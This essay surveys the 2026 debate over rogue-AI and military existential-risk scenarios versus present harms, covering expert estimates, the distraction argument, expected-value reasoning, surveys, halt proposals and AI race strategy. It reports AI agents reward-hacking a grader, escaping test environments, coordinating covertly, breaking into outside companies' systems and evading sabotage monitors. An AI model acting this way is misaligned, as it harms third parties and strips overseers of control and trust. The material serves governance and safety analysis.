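# Rogue-AI and military existential-risk scenarios and what they leave out of AI governance

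## The two scenarios and the dispute over them

Two kinds of scenario have shaped much of the debate about governing artificial intelligence (AI). In one, an AI system far more capable than people escapes their control. In the other, AI determines the outcome of a contest or war between states. Critics argue that both scenarios draw attention and regulation away from the harm AI already does, above all to workers and the distribution of power, and even from the AI that armed forces already use. The dispute is years old, but it reached a mass audience only in September 2026, when most of its positions appeared publicly within a few days.

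### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons on the social platform X. He had worked in the industry for about three years, mostly at Anthropic's rival OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each already announced over the summer that models had broken out of their test environments and entered real computer systems without authorisation.

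Coxon's complaint was narrower than most headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. He said researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make this decision alone. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but worried about what the race would lead it to do later. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. The timing of his departure weakens the suspicion that he was talking up Anthropic's value, but it does less to answer the same suspicion about OpenAI.

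By the next morning Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), had publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The figure was his own, not a company forecast, and was not based on any measurement. He also judged the risk from current systems to be low. Maxwell (2026) included this qualification in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, but much of the later argument ignored it. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long expected AI to advance gradually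 enough for people to make it safe, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

The Pentagon responded on Thursday. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop". His department was then fighting Anthropic in court over limits on military use of the company's models. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports his fuller remark, in which he grouped together mass unemployment, the destruction of humanity and fear of data centres, and dismissed all three. He trusted the free market, and cooperation between companies and government, to deal with any harm.

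Critics of the industry rejected the warning for different reasons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied the same day, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), that extinction by 2030 was not credible and that a decade of such talk had mainly enriched the companies. Lennard (2026) wrote *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had themselves called for a slowdown. Lennard argued that, whatever these executives believed, talk of extinction gave them a convenient way to avoid the harms already on record. A month after Marcus, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that critics should object to the framing rather than the probabilities.

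These people disagreed about different things. Marcus was responding to Coxon's date, the end of the decade. Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036, so a reader could accept it and still agree with Marcus about 2030. Marcus also thinks that many of the researchers are sincere, so his charge that their warnings enrich the companies does not depend on bad faith. Lennard's charge does not depend on any probability. Michael was as dismissive of extinction as anyone, but he did not side with those who worry about jobs and data centres, so doubt about the extreme scenario does not by itself lead to concern for the people whom AI harms now.

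### What the terms mean

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This definition is based on one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he gives in *Existential Risk*. His version covers threats of premature extinction and of the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life. The word "premature" excludes an extinction as late as physics allows, which Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out would not be a catastrophe in any sense that should guide a decision.

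Most people who argue about AI use "existential risk" to mean only extinction, the first half of the definition. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recognises the broader sense, which includes a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia, but recommends using the term primarily for extinction because the AI debate does. That usage can leave out *concentration of power*, the gathering of economic, political or military control in a few companies, states or people. If it became worldwide and irreversible, it could be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition without killing anyone. A critic who raises the power of AI companies may therefore still be discussing existential risk in the broader sense, even if someone who means extinction thinks the critic has changed the subject.

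*Loss of control* is the "rogue AI" scenario, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer correct or stop them. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI's capabilities and risks, classes this scenario as a malfunction and treats misuse separately, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Policymakers still lack a definition precise enough to apply to an actual incident. The summer's test escapes, in which models did something their developers had not authorised, show why they might want one. Both companies said that they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards. People could evidently still intervene, so the escapes were a warning about loss of control but did not meet the definition given here.

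A *superintelligence* is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task. The usual rogue-AI scenario assumes either a superintelligence or an AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, on the reasoning that people could outwit and switch off anything weaker.

*Present harms* are the damage that AI systems and their makers already do: biased decisions, surveillance, job loss, and poor conditions for the workers who label and filter data. Lennard also counts data centres, which have drawn mass opposition in the United States. "Present" refers only to when the harm happens, not to its size.

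*Framing* is a way of describing a problem that settles in advance what counts as the danger, who is responsible and who is the expert. Ball objects to the choice of expert. He observes that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best what it will do to the world, and so reported Hubinger's percentage without asking what it was based on. A forecast of extinction has to consider both whether someone can control a model and how a society, an economy or an army would respond. Knowing how to train a model is relevant to the first question, but much less obviously to the second.

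In the *military framing*, AI is chiefly a weapon or the prize in a race between states. Michael used this framing when he said that the Pentagon must be able to use AI software for all lawful purposes, "in an unconstrained way". Seen this way, a safeguard looks mainly like a handicap. By Coxon's account, the framing also influences people inside AI companies. He told Axios that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about China and OpenAI helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead.

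### Three routes to catastrophe

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls "doom" a catch-all for scenarios ranging from people using AI as a weapon to AI systems escaping human control. War between states belongs with these two, and all three are worth distinguishing because they differ in who does the harm and what would prevent it.

Coxon and Hubinger had in mind a scenario in which an AI has goals of its own, which doesn't require anyone to intend harm. People find it hard to state exactly what they want, so a system may end up with an objective that differs from the one they meant. A system can achieve almost any objective more easily if it keeps running and its goal stays the same, so it has a reason to resist correction. If it is also far more capable than the people trying to correct it, they will fail.

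In deliberate misuse, a person intends the harm. The AI may work exactly as its user wishes; the danger is that it gives a small group an ability that once required a state or a large laboratory. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Fabio Urbina and co-workers used a drug-design AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. These existed only as computer designs, and an attacker would still have to make and deliver the substance. Much of the disagreement about this scenario concerns those two steps.

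An AI error can start a war between states even if the AI is neither rogue nor misused in this sense. In the spring of 2026, according to a CNN investigation retold in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), an American military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely reported components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft had already taken off when officials discovered the error and cancelled the operation. The claim that AI "almost started a war" comes from one of CNN's sources, and boarding a ship is still well short of a nuclear exchange. Even so, the episode is hard to classify as either a real present risk or a speculative existential one, because it had a present cause and could conceivably have led to catastrophe on the largest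 scale. Biddle (2026), a critic of the extinction debate, charged in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that the technology world was imagining doomsdays while a real one flared up between nuclear powers.

Precautions against one of these dangers can leave the others untouched. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might stop a would-be poisoner but would do nothing about a false report in a command centre. A reliable off switch would help against a system that resists correction, but not against a government that does not want to switch it off. The dangers are connected in one way, because states or companies that believe they are in a race have a reason to skip the checks that would catch a system with the wrong goals. This was the core of Coxon's fear.

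Loose vocabulary makes the routes harder to tell apart, and Swoboda and colleagues find it on both sides of the dispute. In a 2023 article, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns of extinction, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere and thinks the warnings are overdone, switched just as freely between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" when he spoke about the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that year. Bengio's usage obscures differences in severity, because a disaster that killed a million people would be catastrophic but humanity would survive it. Gomez's usage confuses severity with timing and so makes existential risk distant by definition, although the two sides disagree about whether it is distant.

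The published odds have the same problem. Axios lists a 10% to 20% chance from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, next to a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two figures cannot be compared or averaged, because Hinton was estimating the chance of extinction and Amodei the chance that things go "really, really badly".

### History

The idea behind the rogue-AI scenario dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could enter a cycle in which each improvement made the next one easier, and so quickly leave human ability far behind. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued at length why people might be unable to control the result. The idea became a public cause in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence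 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including the heads of the leading AI companies and many academics with no stake in those firms. The comparison placed AI among dangers that governments already treated as matters of survival. The statement did not specify how extinction would happen or who would be to blame, which made it easy for people with very different fears to sign. Objections followed within weeks, including one from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who saw the warnings as a diversion by people who were themselves investing in AI.

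### The distraction argument

Gebru's objection and Lennard's, made three years apart, are both versions of the *distraction argument*, the claim that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms.

That sentence contains two claims, and critics often shift from one to the other. One is about what people worry about. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made it in 2024 when she said that focusing entirely on existential threats takes attention away from things that matter now. If she is right, people who read about extinction should then care less about biased software or lost jobs, which researchers can test with surveys and experiments.

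The other claim is that concern about extinction takes up some of the limited legislative time, regulatory staff and funding that would otherwise go to present harms. This has to be tested against statutes, budgets and enforcement records. Axios noted that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction entered the mainstream conversation. They may well go on worrying about all of these at once, but opinion polls cannot settle the claim because a legislature might hear every worry and still pass a law about only one.

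## The case for putting loss of control first

To argue that governments should address loss of control before harms that are already happening, one has to show that it could happen and that effort spent on it would do more good than the same effort spent elsewhere. Most of the published argument concerns the first point. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, that argument has four main premises: goals are hard to specify; almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown; AI may speed up its own improvement; and people could not undo a mistake. Until 2026, support for these premises came mostly from theory and laboratory experiments. There is now evidence from real incidents for the first premise and part of the second, but much less for the other two.

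### Why people might lose control

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the first premise with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. The equivalent in machine learning is *reward hacking*, in which a system trained to earn a score earns it in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a boat-racing program learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

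In July 2026 reward hacking led OpenAI's models to break into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could attack software. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards and did not mean to give the models internet access. Each AI agent, a copy of a model working through a task on its own, had to retrieve a hidden answer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Such unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents got onto the internet, looked for solutions and ended up inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of them already had the right answer, but they went on attacking for days because they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it.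 OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check.

Clearer instructions might not have been enough to prevent the attack, unlike in the story of Midas, whose trouble was the wording of his wish. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on with it. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it.

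The second premise rests on what Bostrom calls instrumental goals, which a system pursues only because they help it achieve something else. These include staying in operation, keeping its present goal, acquiring resources and becoming more capable. The premise does not require an AI to fear death or crave power. The *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that systems built for very different purposes will tend to pursue all of these goals.

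The 2026 incidents support the part of the argument about resources. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they set up an unauthorised message board and divided the labour. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access and information that might help the group. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address.

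The evidence on shutdown is weaker, because neither company describes a model trying to stop people from switching it off. In a September 2026 assessment of four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents varied widely in their behavior. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

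The best evidence for the third premise, that AI may accelerate its own improvement, is what people inside the companies expect. On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand of them published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* presents the letter as a warning about an "intelligence recursion", the cycle that Good described in 1965. Employees know things that outsiders do not, and people asking for a way to slow AI development have less reason to exaggerate than people selling it. Still, "could be close" is a forecast, and the signatories acknowledge that it is hard to predict how much automation would speed things up.

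The case for concern can hold even if progress is slower than this premise assumes. A system that could outwit its human researchers would be just as dangerous if it took them decades to build. Faster progress mainly shortens the time between a warning and the next, more capable model.

No incident can directly confirm the fourth premise, because a mistake that people have studied and repaired was reversible. The argument is that a superintelligence would anticipate attempts to correct it, copy itself to other machines, and embed itself in power grids and financial networks until switching it off would do serious damage. Humanity would then have had only one chance to get it right. Paul Christiano warned about this kind of failure in September.

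People were slow to notice what the AI systems were doing in these incidents. OpenAI staff observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what it meant. Agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and an alert at OpenAI prompted the decisive investigation only on the 19th. Anthropic discovered in August that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that in two of the first three cases Anthropic disclosed, the affected organisations did not know until the company told them. Late discovery did little lasting damage in these cases, but it would matter much more if a system used the time to entrench itself.

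### The claim that none of this had been observed

In November 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that the whole chain lacked evidence. Sixty years after Good, according to the paper, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resisted correction. Self-improvement experiments had levelled off after a cycle or two of modest gains. People, not models, had conceived every major advance in AI design since 2023. Performance had risen smoothly with computing power, without the sudden bend that a runaway process would produce. It also described the failures of existing models, such as inventing facts or flattering users, as ordinary engineering problems.

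The part about misalignment was soon out of date. El Louadi wrote that current models lacked the properties that would make the catastrophic scenarios plausible. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents were coordinating over several days, reasoning about how the grader worked and crossing limits they had written down themselves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds a case in which Britain's AI Security Institute had to work with the software platform GitHub to clear up what an agent had left there.

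El Louadi had also found models' flattery reassuring, because a model that defers too much to people looks nothing like a cold schemer. But deference made the OpenAI incident worse. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another posted "GO", which the first treated as permission.

The claim about self-improvement has held up better. Some companies think they may be close to automating research, but that does not show that each round of improvement makes the next one easier. El Louadi's smooth curves are still less reassuring than they seem, because a capability that improves steadily can pass the point at which existing safeguards stop working. None of the 2026 models was a superintelligence or killed anyone. The incidents make several steps of the argument more credible, but they do not establish its conclusion.

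### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Even a small chance of extinction could therefore deserve attention. Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks.

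His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather would make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked the agency's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

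Price thinks the future of humanity calls for comparison with something safer, and he chooses commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and roughly three serious accidents a year, aviation has about one accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from an AI that could end the species. The limit is generous, because a 1 in 10 million risk to 8 billion people still amounts to 800 expected deaths, while the same odds for a single airliner amount to a tiny fraction of one death. Hubinger's personal estimate of more than 10% is at least a million times higher than the limit.

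The aviation figure comes from counting accidents, and there is no similar record for human extinction. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that anyone who has to decide under uncertainty must work with rough expert judgements. He also argues that the burden of proof should be unequal, as it is in criminal courts, which demand more of the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be far worse than wrongly investigating one, so a sceptic needs a much stronger case than someone who is worried.

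Price's principle is a test of whether to take a risk seriously, not whether to put it first. Price wants a joint approach to short-term and long-term risks. Deciding which risk to put first also requires knowing what work on each would achieve.

### Expected harm and what effort buys

Suppose the chance that AI will kill everyone is 1%. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 80 million expected deaths. The number is an average over possibilities, since the real toll would be either nobody or everybody. Now suppose that some present harm will certainly kill 10,000 people and that a given sum of money would prevent all of those deaths. The extinction risk looks 8,000 times as important. But the same sum will not abolish the 1%. What it buys is

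expected lives saved = 8 billion × the fall in the probability of extinction.

The two uses of the money break even when the risk falls by 10,000 divided by 8 billion, or 0.00000125, which would take it from 1% to 0.999875%.

| The money changes the 1% risk to | Expected lives saved | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 8,000,000 | extinction risk, by a factor of 800 |
| 0.999% | 80,000 | extinction risk, by a factor of 8 |
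| 0.999875% | 10,000 | no difference |
| 0.9999% | 8,000 | present harm |
| 1% (no effect) | 0 | present harm |
| 1.001% | −80,000 | present harm; the other use costs lives |

The formula does not include the original 1%. A larger risk leaves more room for reduction, but by this formula someone who thinks extinction quite likely and sees no way to prevent it should spend the money on the present harm, while someone who thinks extinction improbable but easy to make less likely should spend it on reducing that risk.

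Advocates can fairly point out that the break-even change in risk is small. Critics can fairly reply that nobody can tell a project that lowers the risk to 0.999% from one that lowers it to 0.9999%, even though the ranking reverses between the two. The calculation also counts only the deaths of people now alive. Including the generations who would never be born favours work on preventing extinction, while including severe nonfatal harms, such as losing a livelihood, favours work on present harms.

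This is why El Louadi's verdict that misalignment has "near-zero" tractability weakens the case for priority more than any doubt about the odds does. The companies' own tests are evidence against that verdict. In such a test, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models wrote, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is wary of assuming that they would behave as well elsewhere. No one knows how to convert such figures into a change in the probability of extinction, but they show that effort can change how models behave.

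### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed stranger demands a wallet and threatens some vast harm if he does not get it. The victim hardly believes him, but however small the probability, the mugger can name a harm large enough that paying has the higher expected value. If big stakes always outweigh small probabilities, anyone with a frightening enough story can get any amount of money.

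*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, raises a version of this worry. It compares the concern about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because damnation would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so an argument of this form leaves no room to discuss priorities.

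Price accepts the general point but denies that it applies to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny". The example above does not use infinities either. The objection has some force, though, when applied to the change in risk instead of the risk itself. A single project might shift the odds by one in a billion, and a donor who pays for it because 8 billion lives are at stake is in much the same position as the mugger's victim. This is a reason to be suspicious of grand claims for particular projects, but a weaker reason for governments to do nothing, since their measures could plausibly have a larger effect.

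Richards and colleagues also argued that if AI researchers really believed in the danger, they would want to stop all AI research or put it under controls like those on nuclear weapons. Most would not, they argued, so at some level researchers must regard extinction as remote. That was a reasonable inference in 2023. By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most capable systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Slowing is milder than a ban, but one can no longer infer from researchers' preferences that they don't take the danger seriously.

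### Human frailty

Another objection is that AI may become very dangerous, but does grave harm only when someone is careless, greedy, gullible or malicious. On this view, societies have good reason to guard against those failings anyway, and doing so would also deal with any existential risk, so they have little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence.

Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) attributed Anthropic's incidents to human error, though they had first looked like a perfect example of loss of control. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside firm that built its tests left the models connected to the internet after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without access. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook those targets for part of the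 exercise.

By September Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making the environment look more real barely changed the model's actions, although it acknowledged possible harm more readily. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that it was reckless. Another model worked out that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming without checking that the company was part of the exercise.

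A human error gave the models access, and the models' own faults determined what they did with it. Defenders of the frailty argument can answer that training a reckless model is also a human failing. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that if every fault in a technology counts as human frailty, the claim becomes true of everything and gives no guidance. To be useful, it has to name particular failings, and finding those may require the scenarios that its defenders call unnecessary. Anthropic's testing before release missed the problem partly because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

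The objection still has a good deal of truth in it. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. OpenAI had not applied the monitoring it already used elsewhere, which would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Ordinary care would have helped a lot, but it might not have been enough against OpenAI's agents, which exploited flaws nobody knew about to escape from an environment the company had tested.

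### Checkpoints

Richards and colleagues think that people would have many opportunities to stop a rogue AI. AI depends on humans for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive, much as people need the plants that make oxygen. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, from mining to chip factories, and robotics lags well behind software. It could kill on a vast scale only if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, which governments can refuse to allow. People would see the danger growing at each of these steps and could intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues more simply that if a doomsday computer would be so dangerous, people shouldn't build one.

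Swoboda and colleagues separate the checkpoints that come before a superintelligence exists from those that come after. They put little trust in the later ones because a system better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could earn money on financial markets, deceive people into helping it and break into facilities. This reply is weaker than it looks because it rests largely on a definition. If a superintelligence is defined as something that outdoes people at nearly everything, it will by assumption get past any obstacle that depends on outwitting it. But building mines and factories takes time as well as cleverness, and the definition does not specify how much time cleverness can save.

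Richards and colleagues regard the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system, as more promising. It works only if people recognise a dangerous model in time and then agree to hold back. The incidents bear on both conditions. OpenAI missed early signs for weeks. Anthropic found that its new sabotage monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. But once OpenAI understood what had happened, it locked away the main model and paused part of its training, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The checkpoint worked as Richards and colleagues said it could, though only after the break-in.

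Agreeing to stop is harder. When the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found that leading figures in the industry were coming to think a slowdown might be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. The first company to stop would fall behind its competitors and remove little of the danger. The checkpoints argument shows that people could stop, but it doesn't show that anyone in this position would.

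### Why experts disagree

Specialists' estimates of existential risk from AI range from effectively zero (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find the beliefs behind these differences. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

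Respondents disagreed sharply about whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Overall, 35% agreed that they can. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the average was 3.4 among those who wanted human-surpassing AI soon and 1.8 among those who wanted it never to be built. Much of the dispute about extinction is therefore about whether people could turn off a badly behaved AI.

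Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety theory. In the paper's breakdown, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (The abstract puts the share who had heard of it at only 21%, which is hard to reconcile with the 37% who knew at least a little.) People who already worry about catastrophe are the most likely to read about it, so the finding doesn't show that the sceptics would change their minds if they read more. The most worried respondents were themselves slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

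The clusters also don't match two camps of believers and deniers. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Those views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, and together they are close to Price's position.

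The sample can't support precise claims about the profession. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Only about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The much larger AI Impacts survey, which Field cites, covered thousands of authors at a leading AI conference, and roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which each cluster could cite in its favour. The agents did things no one told them to do, as the second cluster would expect, but in Anthropic's cases they did so in single-minded pursuit of their assigned task, much like a badly designed tool.

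### From testing to a halt

People who put loss of control first propose remedies that vary greatly in ambition. The mildest would make development safer without slowing it much. Anthropic has added the missing scenarios to its pre-release testing. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in training and tests that let its more capable models use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-severity alert is false. METR wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and examine their training data.

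"Pacing the Frontier" goes further than this. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that its signatories, who include senior executives, want the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The proposal responds to the problem that no company can stop alone. People who disagree about the danger can sign the same letter, because building the tools does not commit anyone to using them. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed it.

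The most drastic proposal is a worldwide stop. Barnett and Scher (2025) make it in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that regards loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. First, states would build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, especially by controlling the specialised chips it needs. Later, they would begin a "Halt", an international moratorium on the most advanced systems until researchers could justify confidence that it was safe to resume, which might take decades.

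Barnett and Scher compare this with three alternatives. In a US National Project, the government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies and little regulation. Under Threat of Sabotage, states restrain one another by threatening to disrupt rivals' AI projects. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four dangers, including a permanent bad regime such as a stable global dictatorship.

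| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the two researchers' judgements, and they describe each scenario once it exists, not the chance of bringing it about. Under the expected-harm formula, a successful halt might lower the risk more than any test could, but a failed campaign for one might hardly lower it. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. It also depends on knowing who is training what, which is feasible while the most advanced models require many thousands of chips, but they warn that this requirement could change. Even their preferred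 scenario carries a medium risk of a permanent bad regime, which is unsurprising because any institution able to stop AI development everywhere would hold a great deal of power.

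## AI as a weapon, a race between states and a tool already in use

The halt Barnett and Scher propose would work only if rival governments stopped together and could check on one another. Many strategists doubt that governments would stop, because AI might decide a war and no government wants to lose it. Current American policy is much closer to these strategists' arguments than to the case for a halt. Other critics think both camps overlook the AI that armed forces already use under human command.

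### The case for staying ahead

The strategic case starts from the possibility that AI could give one state a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that no rival could resist it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of this advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower others but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's power and water systems might be enough to achieve this. With a "strategic monopoly", the state would no longer have to fear even nuclear retaliation. AI might make this possible by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers so that an attacker could destroy them first, or by running a missile defence good enough to stop any surviving missiles. A superintelligence would be more dangerous to rivals than any one of these weapons, because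 its owner could use it to speed up all military research.

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, so some of the same people promote both scenarios. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, when the paper appeared.

If a decisive advantage is possible, the simplest conclusion is that one's own country should get it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in June 2024. He feared a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. He also thought a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because the leader could give up part of it to work longer on alignment and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress,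 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds several unsupported assumptions in Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have to let the United States win the race without attacking it. China would then have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to disarm it without unacceptable losses. The United States would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, although the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about alignment. Even a complete American success could concentrate power in the hands of a dictator at home.

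A lead in AI might not be decisive. In *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but have no such advantage over one at level 29. Keeping a rival fifteen levels behind would be difficult, because the rival could steal the leading model. On a separate five-level scale of computer security, AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, and only a company at level 5 could resist the most determined operations of the strongest states.

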